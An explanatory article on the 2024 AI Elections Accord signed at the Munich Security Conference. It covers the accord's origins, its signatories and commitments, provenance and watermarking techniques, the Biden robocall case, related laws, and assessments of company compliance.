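# The Munich Security Conference and the 2024 AI Elections Accord

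## The Munich Security Conference and the making of the accord

The Munich Security Conference is a meeting on international security policy held in Munich each February. On 16 February 2024, the opening day of the 60th conference, 20 technology companies used the event to announce the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, without legal force, against AI-made audio, video and images that deceive voters. Seven more companies signed it later, bringing the total to 27. The conference afterwards acted as the accord's convener. Participants have also debated AI at the conference as a military technology and as a field of rivalry between states.

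### A private forum without resolutions

Ewald-Heinrich von Kleist, a Munich publisher, founded the conference in 1963. As a young Wehrmacht officer, he had belonged to the circle around Claus von Stauffenberg that tried to kill Hitler in 1944. The conference first met on 30 November and 1 December, after the crises over Berlin and Cuba. According to the conference's tribute to Kleist, the Western allies then had no independent place to talk outside official channels. Henry Kissinger and Helmut Schmidt, later the German chancellor, were among the first guests.

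For decades only a few dozen people attended the conference, mostly West Germans, Americans and others from NATO states, and they discussed Western policy in the Cold War. Kleist and his successor Horst Teltschik then began inviting Central and Eastern Europeans and Russians. According to the conference's own history, chief executives, human rights activists and environmentalists now attend alongside military leaders. The organisers have not invited Russian officials since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

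More than 500 people attended in 2024, and tickets are not sold. The conference's staff plan the main programme, which had about sixty sessions that year, and other organisations apply to hold side events around it. According to the Austrian Parliament's background dossier *Die Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz* (2026), the chair sets the themes and chooses the guests, though partners' and participants' interests now limit that freedom. Christoph Heusgen, a German diplomat, was chair at the time of the accord. Wolfgang Ischinger, chair from 2008 to 2022, returned to the post in February 2025 as a stand-in for Jens Stoltenberg, the former NATO secretary general. Stoltenberg was still Norway's finance minister when the dossier appeared in February 2026.

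The conference adopts no closing document. Guests can speak more freely because they have no text to negotiate, but the conference cannot bind anyone. Any agreement made in Munich is between the parties who sign it there. In 2011 the United States and Russia used the conference to complete the ratification of New START, a nuclear arms treaty. The technology companies used it in much the same way in 2024 to sign the AI Elections Accord, which has far less force than a treaty.

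The technology industry, whose companies made the accord's promises, was also the Munich Security Conference's largest source of funds. The conference's *Annual Report 2024* puts income for the 2023/24 financial year at about €20.1 million, of which private-sector partners gave 79%, foundations 11% and governments 9%. Technology companies supplied 40% of the private money, finance and services 26% and defence 16%. The technology share was nearly a third of the conference's whole income. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were all supporters that year, and all four companies or their parents signed the accord. The conference caps any single supporter at 8% of its budget, which limits what one company could demand, but the cap does not apply to an industry as a whole.

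### Why the companies wanted an accord

One reason was the number of elections in 2024. The companies cited elections in more than 40 countries, with over four billion potential voters. Other counts were higher. The Associated Press reported more than 50 national elections, and Microsoft reported more than 65 nations voting between the start of March and the end of December alone. These figures clearly do not all count the same thing, but by any of them 2024 was an exceptional year.

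The other reason was deepfakes, which are realistic audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described how cheap these had become in *Meeting the moment* (2024), a company post published on the day of the launch. A Microsoft lab had used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to produce videos of Smith giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, with matching voice and lip movements. Smith speaks no more than a few words of either language.

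The best-known election case came from Slovakia. Days before the September 2023 vote, AI-generated recordings spread online in which a liberal candidate appeared to discuss raising the price of beer and rigging the election. Fact-checkers hurried to expose the recordings, but people had already shared them widely as real, according to the Associated Press article *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024). That article misdates the election to November; NPR's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Bond, 2024) gives the correct month. Neither article offers evidence that the recordings changed the result. The case mattered to the companies because a fake that appears in the last days of a campaign leaves almost no time for a correction to reach the people who heard it.

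Deepfake videos of the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, circulated from December 2023. In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary.

Not everyone thought AI was the right target. Misinformation experts told O'Brien and Swenson that cheapfakes, which are misleading edits made without AI, remained a major threat. The US agency responsible for election security expected generative AI to amplify existing risks but probably not to create new ones. In a report that Bond quotes, researchers at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that the leading technological threat to the year's elections was the spread of false and hateful material on social media, whatever tools had made it. On that view, an accord about AI content let the platforms promise action on the newer and smaller part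 of the problem.

The US Congress had passed no law on AI in politics, but lawmakers in some 32 states had introduced bills on election deepfakes since the start of the year, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The European Union was close to approving its AI Act. A joint pledge let the companies show that they were acting before anyone forced them to. This was plausibly part of its appeal, though none of the executives said so at the launch.

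The companies also had a practical reason to act together. Smith pointed out that deepfakes involve both the companies whose tools can make them and the companies whose services spread them. If an image generator labels a picture, the label does little good when the social network carrying the picture cannot read that label. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, similarly told Bond that AI content moves very quickly between platforms.

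### How the text came about

Smith's post gives the fullest account of the accord's origins, though it is brief. Smith wrote that towards the end of 2023, deepfakes were being discussed in capitals around the world. According to the post, nearly everyone agreed that something had to be done, but too few people were doing enough, especially together. Smith wrote that the feeling that time was running out "sparked the collaborative work" behind the accord. If that is right, the companies had perhaps two or three months to agree on a text.

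Smith did not say whether Microsoft or another company made the first move. His post, the joint press release and the conference's announcement include neither the date of a first draft nor the drafters' names. O'Brien and Swenson reported that "major platforms" helped to broker the agreement, but did not specify which. Executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok came to Munich to present it. The brokers were probably among these companies, but a company's attendance at the launch is weak evidence that it helped write the accord.

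The companies had settled the text before they arrived. An announcement of the pending accord had gone out in advance, and the Munich Security Conference's online version, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), is headed as a proposal for public signature in Munich on 16 February. The conference posted it without earlier drafts, so outsiders cannot tell which clauses the companies disputed or removed.

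Heusgen said at the launch that the conference was "proud to offer a platform" for the companies. That describes a host, and nothing in the announcements suggests that conference staff helped draft the accord. Munich could offer a fixed date, a large press corps and an audience that included heads of government. The Munich Security Conference's *MSC Welcomes the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments"* (2024), published after the Seoul AI summit that May, described the conference's role in stronger terms, calling it the accord's "convener".

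Clegg said that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant to impose a "straitjacket" on everybody. O'Brien and Swenson thought the vague commitments and the lack of binding requirements had probably helped to win over such a varied group. The eight commitments apply only where they are relevant to the services a company provides. Without that limit, it is hard to see how Arm, which designs chips, could have signed the same text as TikTok.

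Bond adds a reason specific to American politics. Conservatives had been campaigning in Congress and in the courts against the way platforms handled election falsehoods, and some companies had already scaled back that work. An accord built on detection, labelling and public education was less risky for the companies than one that required them to remove political content.

Some signatories were ready to do more than the accord requires. In the post in which Smith presented it, for example, Microsoft promised to remove and ban deceptive AI election content from LinkedIn and its gaming network. The shared text is therefore close to what the most reluctant signatory would accept. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gave the companies credit for signing but told the Associated Press that the language "isn't quite as strong as one might have expected".

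### The launch

Executives presented the accord on the Friday when delegates learned that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died in prison. Several politicians joined them, and the Munich Security Conference (2024) published their remarks. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, called the accord a clear step in the right direction. Věra Jourová of the European Commission welcomed voluntary action and added that the Commission would insist on "full compliance with all the laws". Mark Warner, the chairman of the US Senate's intelligence committee, singled out the companies' willingness to mark AI content and record where it came from. Three months later, he wrote to ask them what they had done. Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, spoke of the reasons "why we signed this accord", although only companies had signed it and no government took on any obligation.

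The most surprising signatory was X, which the advance announcement had not named. After buying the company, then called Twitter, Elon Musk, who described himself as a "free speech absolutist", had sharply cut its content-moderation teams. Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, said in the joint press release, the AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), that X would work with its peers while protecting free speech. The commitments were so flexible that signing obliged X to change very little, but it brought into the accord a network on which, according to researchers whom Bond cites, misinformation had surged.

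Midjourney, a San Francisco company that ran one of the most popular AI image generators of the time, did not sign the accord. It did not immediately answer the Associated Press when asked why. Its absence left a gap, because if a signatory's image tool blocked a request, the user could try Midjourney instead.

The day before the accord's launch, OpenAI, one of its signatories, unveiled Sora, a system that makes realistic videos of up to a minute from a short written description.

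### From 20 signatories to 27

Grouping the signatories by their main business shows how far the accord reached beyond the makers of chatbots and the social networks.

| Main business | Signed at the launch | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and tools that generate content | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI | LG AI Research |
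| Social platforms | LinkedIn, Snap, TikTok, X | |
| Security software | McAfee, Trend Micro | Gen |
| Checking where content comes from, or whether it is fake | Truepic | TrueMedia |
| Chip design | Arm | |
| Other software and services | Nota | GitHub, Intuit, NetApp, Zefr |

The categories overlap: Google and Meta belong in both of the first two rows, since they build models and also own YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. ElevenLabs had a particular reason to sign, because researchers believed that its voice-cloning technology was used to make the Biden robocall. LinkedIn and GitHub signed separately from their parent company, Microsoft, so the 27 signatories amount to 25 independent organisations.

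Sources differ on the number of signatories, mostly because they counted at different times. The accord had 20 signatories on 16 February. Maeil Business Newspaper's *LG joins global front countering deepfake content* (2024) reported 23 by mid-March, with LG AI Research as the only Korean member. On 14 May the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2024) announced letters to "every signatory" and listed 26 names. CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024) gave the same total that month. The conference's statement on the Seoul summit, issued at least a week after Warner's letters, still gave the number as 23.

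The twenty-seventh signatory was Zefr, a company that helps advertisers check the content their ads appear beside. Zefr is not on Warner's list, and its press notice, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), is headed October 2024 but gives no signing date. It most likely joined between mid-May and October. Later writers have sometimes given all the signings a single date. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), for example, dates all 27 to February 2024.

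Companies had to write to the conference to join, and the conference agreed to coordinate the signatories and arrange their meetings. The first meeting since the launch took place in Rio de Janeiro between 19 and 21 November 2024, during one of the conference's regional gatherings. The US presidential election had taken place two weeks earlier, and the participants discussed the deceptive use of AI in elections that were already over. The companies may well have been in touch with one another before then, but the conference did not bring them together in person during the campaigns.

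## What the accord asks of its signatories

The accord contains a definition, seven goals and eight commitments. Summaries often make it sound firmer than it is. The Brennan Center (2024), for example, described pledges to "remove deceptive content when needed", but the text on the Munich Security Conference's website contains no such pledge.

### What counts as deceptive content

The accord's central term, "Deceptive AI Election Content", covers sound recordings, videos and pictures made with AI that are both convincing and deceptive. They either misrepresent how candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" look, sound or behave, or misinform voters about the time, place or method of casting a lawful vote.

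This definition is fairly narrow. It excludes crude fakes because they are not convincing, and obvious parodies because they do not deceive. The content must also involve either an important figure in the election or the rules for voting. An AI-made video of masked strangers burning ballots would arguably meet neither condition, although it could do as much harm as a fake speech.

The accord's definition excludes written text. The Brennan Center criticised this omission because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation in the United States and abroad. The definition also excludes cheapfakes. The companies acknowledged that such edits can serve similar purposes but made no specific commitment about them.

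The accord applies to large public platforms and to "open foundational models", which anyone can download and run. It excludes research models, demos and products mainly for business customers. The commitments on generators would not apply to the business version of an image generator, even if an advertising agency used it to make a fake.

The accord's clause on scope covers open models, although Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that the accord does not mention open-source AI systems. In the same article, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center rightly warned that company commitments cannot stop people from misusing open models. Once someone has downloaded a model, its maker can no longer block a request or ban the user.

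### From goals to commitments

The companies' seven goals are prevention (making fakes harder to produce), provenance (making them easier to trace), detection (making them easier to spot), responsive protection (responding to incidents), evaluation (learning from incidents together), public awareness (teaching the public about deepfakes) and resilience (giving other people tools for defence).

Some of these goals go further than the commitments that follow. One goal is "swift and proportionate responses" to incidents, but no commitment includes a time limit or the word "swift". Another is a collective effort to evaluate what happened, but no commitment provides for a joint evaluation. The companies agreed to take the eight steps only "through 2024", so the commitments had lapsed well before the US midterms of 2026.

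Signatories first commit to supporting the development of tools that identify realistic AI images or certify where content came from, and to continuing to invest in provenance. The work "could include" classifiers, watermarks or signed metadata. They are also "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI content, "as appropriate". Under this wording, a company could spend all of 2024 on research, label nothing and still have a case that it had complied.

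Under the second commitment, companies assess the models in scope to understand how people might abuse them. Brad Smith's post for Microsoft attached a much longer list to these opening commitments. It includes sensible measures that are not in the accord, such as red-team exercises (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), blocks on abusive prompts and rapid bans for offenders.

Under the third commitment, companies that distribute content are "seeking to detect" deceptive election content on their platforms if its creators intend it for the public and viewers could mistake it for real. The commitment therefore does not cover private messages. The methods "might include" detection software, reading the identifiers that AI companies attach, asking uploaders to disclose their use of AI, and giving the public a way to report fakes.

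Under the fourth commitment, platforms are "seeking to appropriately address" what they detect. The accord's examples are publishing a policy and working to provide context about AI content. Platforms must also pay attention to satire, art, documentary and political expression. A company can meet this commitment by labeling a post, and perhaps by reviewing it and deciding to leave it alone. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Governing, "Seeking is one thing, doing is another". Technology companies were laying off trust and safety staff at the time.

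The remaining four commitments are looser still:

- **Sharing between companies.** Signatories share best practices and are "exploring pathways" to share tools and technical signals.
- **Transparency.** They inform the public about how they deal with deceptive content, for instance by publishing policies or giving updates on provenance research.
- **Outside experts.** They continue to engage with civil society groups and academics. A company that already did so had nothing new to do.
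- **Public awareness.** They support education campaigns, tools that give users context, open-source software or other organisations' work.

The accord does not require signatories to remove any content, meet numerical targets, report on a schedule or submit to outside audits, and it sets no penalties. Its wording is so loose that a signatory could probably break it only by doing nothing.

As a partial remedy, the Brennan Center proposed that each company report monthly on its staff and spending for detecting AI content, the results of its risk assessments, the amount of AI content it removed, and the number of its moderators fluent in the languages of the countries holding elections. Norden suggested progress reports at least every quarter. The transparency commitment permits such reports, but a company can also claim to have met it by publishing a single policy page.

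### One image, from generator to platform

Suppose someone uses one signatory's image generator to make a realistic picture of a candidate taking a bribe, then posts it on another signatory's social network. The accord relies mainly on C2PA metadata, a watermark and a classifier to let the network recognise the picture as AI-generated.

C2PA metadata is a record stored in the image file. The generator records which product made the picture, when, and that AI was involved. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image data, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. When the file arrives, the network's software can check the signature and the hash. A valid signature shows that the record came from the holder of that key, and a matching hash shows that nobody has changed the image since. If both checks succeed, the network can add an "AI-generated" label automatically.

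This works well as long as the record stays with the picture. A screenshot creates a new file without it. Some platforms and messaging apps also discard metadata when they compress an upload, so a user can lose the record by accident. The Brennan Center called C2PA marks "trivially easy to remove". A missing record proves little, because many genuine photographs have none.

The generator embeds a watermark in the picture itself by making tiny changes to the pixels, in a pattern that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression, though heavy editing may still destroy it. The network also needs the right detector, because one built for Google's SynthID does not recognise another company's watermark. Sharing detectors widely solves that problem, but a forger who has one can keep editing a picture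 until the detector no longer responds. The Brennan Center hoped that Google would share the technology behind SynthID with the other signatories.

Smith's post also mentions fingerprinting as a fallback. The generator's owner calculates a code from each picture and stores the code in a secure database. If the metadata disappears, the network can recalculate the code and look for a match. This works only if the company keeps the database and lets others search it.

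A classifier is the only one of the three techniques that can catch a fake carrying no signal from its generator, but it is also the most likely to flag a genuine photograph as artificial. Its developers train it on many real and AI-made images until it can estimate how likely a new image is to be artificial. The network using the classifier then chooses a score above which it will act.

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 uploaded images, 100 are AI-made. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 2% of the real ones would flag 90 AI images and 198 real ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings would be false. A platform can reduce false warnings by raising the classifier's threshold, but it will then miss more fakes. Images from new generators are harder to detect because the classifier's training data did not include them.

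The picture may also lack a watermark or identifying metadata from the start, because the forger used a generator from a company outside the accord, or ran an open model at home and switched off the code that adds a watermark. The network must then rely on its classifier, users' reports and the uploader's honesty. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that no combination of metadata, watermarks and classifiers can fully remove the risk.

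### The Biden robocall as a test

The fake Biden robocall went out two days before New Hampshire's primary and nearly four weeks before the accord. It was a convincing AI imitation of a candidate, so it easily fits the accord's definition.

The accord's commitments are hard to apply to the call because it reached voters by telephone. The commitments on detection and response cover content hosted on signatories' online platforms, so they would have applied only once someone posted a recording online, after the call had reached its targets. No telephone company signed the accord. The commitments on generators could have applied to the voice-cloning tool, but a phone line does not carry an audio file's metadata, and an ordinary phone does not check for watermarks. A watermark might have helped investigators identify the tool later, if it had survived the call.

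On 8 February 2024, eight days before the accord's launch, the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC (2024), announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the ruling placed robocalls using these voices under the existing rules for artificial and prerecorded voices, although the agency's headline called such calls illegal. According to another law firm, Steptoe, the rules mainly require callers to obtain the recipient's express consent first.

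The political consultant Steve Kramer was behind the calls. He worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the Democratic nomination, but admitted devising the scheme without Phillips's knowledge, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The calls appeared to come from the personal mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping to run Biden's write-in campaign, Fortune (2024) reported.

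The case against Kramer depended more on that false number than on the fake voice, since a human impressionist calling from the same number could have broken the same law. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine for caller ID spoofing in May 2024 and finalised it in September.

In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. That November, a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear in a civil case brought by the League of Women Voters. Kramer said he would not pay, and he had also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. Lingo Telecom, which had relayed the calls, agreed to pay $1 million to settle its own FCC case, as Feiner reported for The Verge. The company had earlier denied any part in producing the calls and said it had followed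 all the rules.

### How other pledges and laws compare

The accord was one of several attempts to control deceptive AI content. These attempts differ most in who has to act and what happens if those parties do not.

| Measure | Who has to act | Main duty on AI content | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich accord, 2024 | The 27 signatories | Seek to detect and address deceptive election content | Nobody |
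| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven AI companies, later joined by others | Develop watermarks or provenance systems for audio and visual content | Nobody |
| EU election guidelines, 2024 | Very large platforms and search engines | Reduce risks to elections, including by labelling deepfakes | European Commission, under the Digital Services Act |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act, applied from 2026 | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Mark AI output and label deepfakes | National authorities and the EU's AI Office |
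| US state deepfake laws | Platforms, or people who distribute deepfakes, depending on the state | Remove, label or refrain from distributing certain content | State officials, prosecutors or private plaintiffs |

The White House commitments of July 2023 were also voluntary. They cover more than elections, including safety testing and cybersecurity, and their provenance pledge is not tied to an election year. After eight more companies joined in September 2023, the commitments covered ten of the accord's 20 original signatories. The Brennan Center considered many of the accord's pledges the same as the White House commitments or very similar to them. The accord mainly added platforms that distribute content, since TikTok, Snap and X had not signed the earlier commitments.

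Platforms soon had stronger reasons to act in the European Union, where the European Commission issued election guidelines under the Digital Services Act in March 2024. The guidelines are recommendations, but a platform that does not follow them has to show that its own measures work equally well. The act itself requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X, LinkedIn and Snapchat, to assess and reduce serious risks to elections. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

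Article 50 of the AI Act is the closest legal counterpart to the accord's commitments on generators. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this grace period has expired. All of the article's duties on AI content are therefore in force.

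According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers have to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and provide a means of detecting it. The accord does not cover text. In August 2026, Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories, set out how it would mark text written by its Claude models, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The Commission has not identified any single technique that meets the EU AI Act's standards, so providers need to combine several, as the law firm Paul Weiss pointed out.

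People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to tell their audience about deepfakes. They must use a label that people can see or hear, not just a hidden mark. A consultant who sent a Biden-style robocall to European voters would have to announce that the voice was artificial. Obviously satirical or artistic work needs only a less intrusive disclosure.

The AI Act still leaves gaps that matter for elections. Private individuals who make deepfakes and share them on social media do not have to label them if the activity is purely personal and non-professional. Someone who releases an open model only as a component, not as part of a complete AI system, has no marking duty either. Platforms that only carry other people's content are not responsible under Article 50, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The Act therefore does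 not stop platforms from stripping metadata from uploads, and any duty to preserve it has to come from other law, such as the Digital Services Act. Fines for providers and professional users can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

**US state laws** have faced constitutional challenges. California's AB 2655 would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. The accord contains no such duty, and X, one of its signatories, challenged the law in court. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Judge John Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. He found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed in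 September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by lawyers for one of the challengers.

Later that August, Mendez also struck down AB 2839, which allowed lawsuits against anyone who knowingly and with malice distributed deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election. Satirists could avoid liability by labelling their work. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that less restrictive means were available, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a platform may remove or label a deepfake even when a state cannot order it to. This gives voluntary commitments a larger role in the United States than in Europe.

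Hawaii had gone further and made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive election media. *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) describes how Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the Babylon Bee, a satire site, in January 2026 and permanently blocked the law.

A dispute over Montana's law requiring disclosures on deepfake campaign material was still going on during the 2026 midterm campaign (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). Accountability in State Government, a political committee, had altered candidates' photographs in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation, and the committee sued.

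On 16 September 2026, Judge Susan Watters blocked the commissioner and the attorney general from enforcing the law against the committee and Dan Bartel, the former legislator who coordinates its advertising (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). She found that the law was probably too broad, even though protecting elections is a compelling interest. The order is preliminary and covers only those two plaintiffs, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else.

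## What the companies reported and how they were judged

The accord does not require progress reports, so most of the public record comes from the companies' answers to outsiders. The first outsider to question them was Senator Mark Warner, three months after the launch.

### The letters to Warner

On 14 May 2024, Senator Mark Warner sent the signatories nine questions and gave them ten days to answer. The letters, published by Warner's office (2024), went further than the accord. He asked how many people had engaged with each company's education campaigns, whether businesses reselling its AI tools had to keep the provenance signals, and whether the company would join a common database of content that broke platforms' rules.

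*Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), released by the senator's office on 7 August, lists replies from 20 companies. Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota had not replied.

Some replies described concrete measures. OpenAI reported attaching C2PA metadata to images and developing classifiers to recognise AI-made ones. Google pointed to its SynthID watermark and to limits on the election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. Those limits went beyond the accord, which does not cover text. Meta described its labels for AI content, while X relied largely on existing rules.

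TikTok gave one of the few large figures, reporting that 37 million creators had labelled content as AI-made. Many people therefore used the label, but forgers have no reason to label their fakes, and the figure doesn't measure how many fakes went unlabelled. One critic searched the companies' replies for "any number" on the impact of their measures and found none.

Warner thanked the companies for their "thoughtful engagement" but found a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies. Few gave users a clear way to report impersonation. He also saw little sustained work with local media and election officials, and no robust, standard system for companies to share information about fakes.

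Less than two weeks earlier, a video shared by Elon Musk, X's owner, had tested the platform's existing rules. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". The video's maker, Christopher Kohls, had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post did not. The accord excludes obvious parody, so X could argue that it did not cover the video, though that argument is weaker for people who saw only Musk's unlabelled post. Kohls later challenged California's deepfake laws in court.

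### The Brennan Center's assessment

In February 2025, the Brennan Center published an assessment of all 27 signatories. It drew on three opportunities that companies had had to report.

| Opportunity | Date | Companies that responded |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's letter | May 2024 | About 85% |
| Progress update on the accord's website | September 2024 | Fewer than half |
| The Brennan Center's own request | December 2024 | 12 of 27 |

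Warner listed 20 replies from the 26 companies he had written to, which is less than 85%. The 85% figure probably also counts Microsoft's reply for its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub, which would bring the total to 22. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok used all three opportunities.

For each of the eight commitments, the researchers rated a company's report as showing that the company had met it, partly met it, or made no progress or given no information. They set aside commitments that did not fit a company's business, such as a policy on deceptive posts for Arm. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the commitments across the three opportunities to report, and 75% in their replies to Warner.

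The researchers accepted every company's claims without checking them against outside evidence. Their ratings therefore measure how fully each company described its work, not whether watermarks survived uploads, moderators found many fakes, or people learned anything from education campaigns.

The assessment's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), gives Google two different ratings for its public education commitment. Google's update for the accord's website mentioned support for media literacy in general terms and received a "partially met". Its letter to Warner received a "met" because it listed information panels, support for a fact-checking fund and €25 million of spending. Google may have done the same work in both cases. In the final table, the researchers used each company's best rating from the three opportunities, which favoured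 companies that replied more often.

Poor ratings are just as hard to interpret. Missing reports accounted for 65.5% of the "not met" ratings, so most of these ratings show only that a company did not report, not that it did nothing. Companies that did reply also had an excuse for some omissions, because none of Warner's nine questions asked how they had assessed their models for risk, although the accord commits them to doing so.

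The replies to the Brennan Center varied widely. Amazon (2025) wrote about encryption, security certificates, tests for chemical and nuclear risks, and invisible watermarks in its new image and video generators, but did not mention elections. Arm sent a paragraph on its work with the C2PA standard. Google referred the researchers to its existing update on the accord and devoted its new material to the separate White House commitments.

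Other companies were even vaguer. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but did not describe how they did so. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation.

The Brennan Center's criticism of the accord is stronger than its scores for individual companies. Without common measures or outside audits, even a detailed reply was hard to verify. The center proposed that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society.

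### Whether the feared harm came in 2024

AI fakes appeared in 2024, but the Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed the result of any major election. It warned, however, that the technology was already damaging the information voters rely on.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases collected by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that people could have made similar versions of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The sample contains only cases that journalists noticed, so it probably misses fakes that circulated in private groups.

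The companies' own figures also suggest a limited problem. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. That share excludes anything the fact-checkers never reviewed. OpenAI reported that in the month before the US election it rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main tickets. This figure counts requests, many of which may have been jokes, and doesn't include any images the same users then made with other tools.

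Politicians also did not need AI to spread falsehoods. Donald Trump repeatedly claimed in speeches that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* presents this false claim alongside polling from October 2024, in which more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

Romania is the most serious possible exception. In December 2024, its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, citing evidence of Russian interference and the extensive use of AI, according to Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*. The intelligence that Romania declassified mainly described coordinated accounts and paid promotion on TikTok for Călin Georgescu, the candidate who had come first. Using software to promote a candidate's real videos may break election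 law, but it does not make those videos deceptive under the accord's definition. The case therefore shows how much the accord left out. It is poor evidence that deepfakes can overturn an election, though it is sometimes cited as proof.

None of this shows that the accord worked. Some of the safeguards are older than the accord. OpenAI, for example, had announced in January 2024 that its image generator would refuse requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. Signatories' tools also did not reliably refuse to make election fakes. *Fake Image Factories*, a Center for Countering Digital Hate report published weeks after the launch, found that popular image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of tests. The tools tested included ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Midjourney, whose maker had not signed the accord.

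Forgers could therefore get convincing pictures from signatories throughout much of the campaign. If the pictures had little effect, it is more likely because voters are hard to persuade and older forms of deception were already easy and common than because of the accord. To show that the accord helped, researchers would need to compare how fakes spread before and after it, or on signatories' services and on others, but the companies did not publish the data to do so.

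### After the commitments lapsed

The commitments ended with 2024, but the conference followed that November's meeting in Rio de Janeiro with another roundtable for the companies in Munich in February 2025. Shortly before the Munich conference, Just Security argued that companies should make election work part of their normal operations, because critical moments had fallen outside the dates of temporary measures. It also called on them to publish figures on enforcement and on the accuracy of automated decisions, and to give independent researchers better access to data.

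Meanwhile, AI video of politicians was becoming ordinary. Andrew Cuomo's first advertisement for New York's 2025 mayoral election showed an AI-made Cuomo driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. The Tow Center's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) described how platforms were normalising AI video of public figures, which had once been off-limits. Viewers could easily recognise Cuomo's advertisement as artificial, and he had chosen to depict himself. But as campaigns use such images more often, voters can infer less from a visible sign of AI about whether someone is trying to deceive them.

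Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, warned against complacency after the 2024 elections. Isabel Linzer told Route Fifty that both politicians and "bad actors" were growing more comfortable with AI tools (*AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025). Her colleague Tim Harper urged platforms to renew their 2024 commitments (*American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, The American Prospect, 2026).

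Warner tried again on 16 March 2026, the week after the National Republican Senatorial Committee released AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate candidate. His office published a letter to 17 companies in *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). At least seven of them had never signed the accord, including Midjourney, Reddit and Bluesky.

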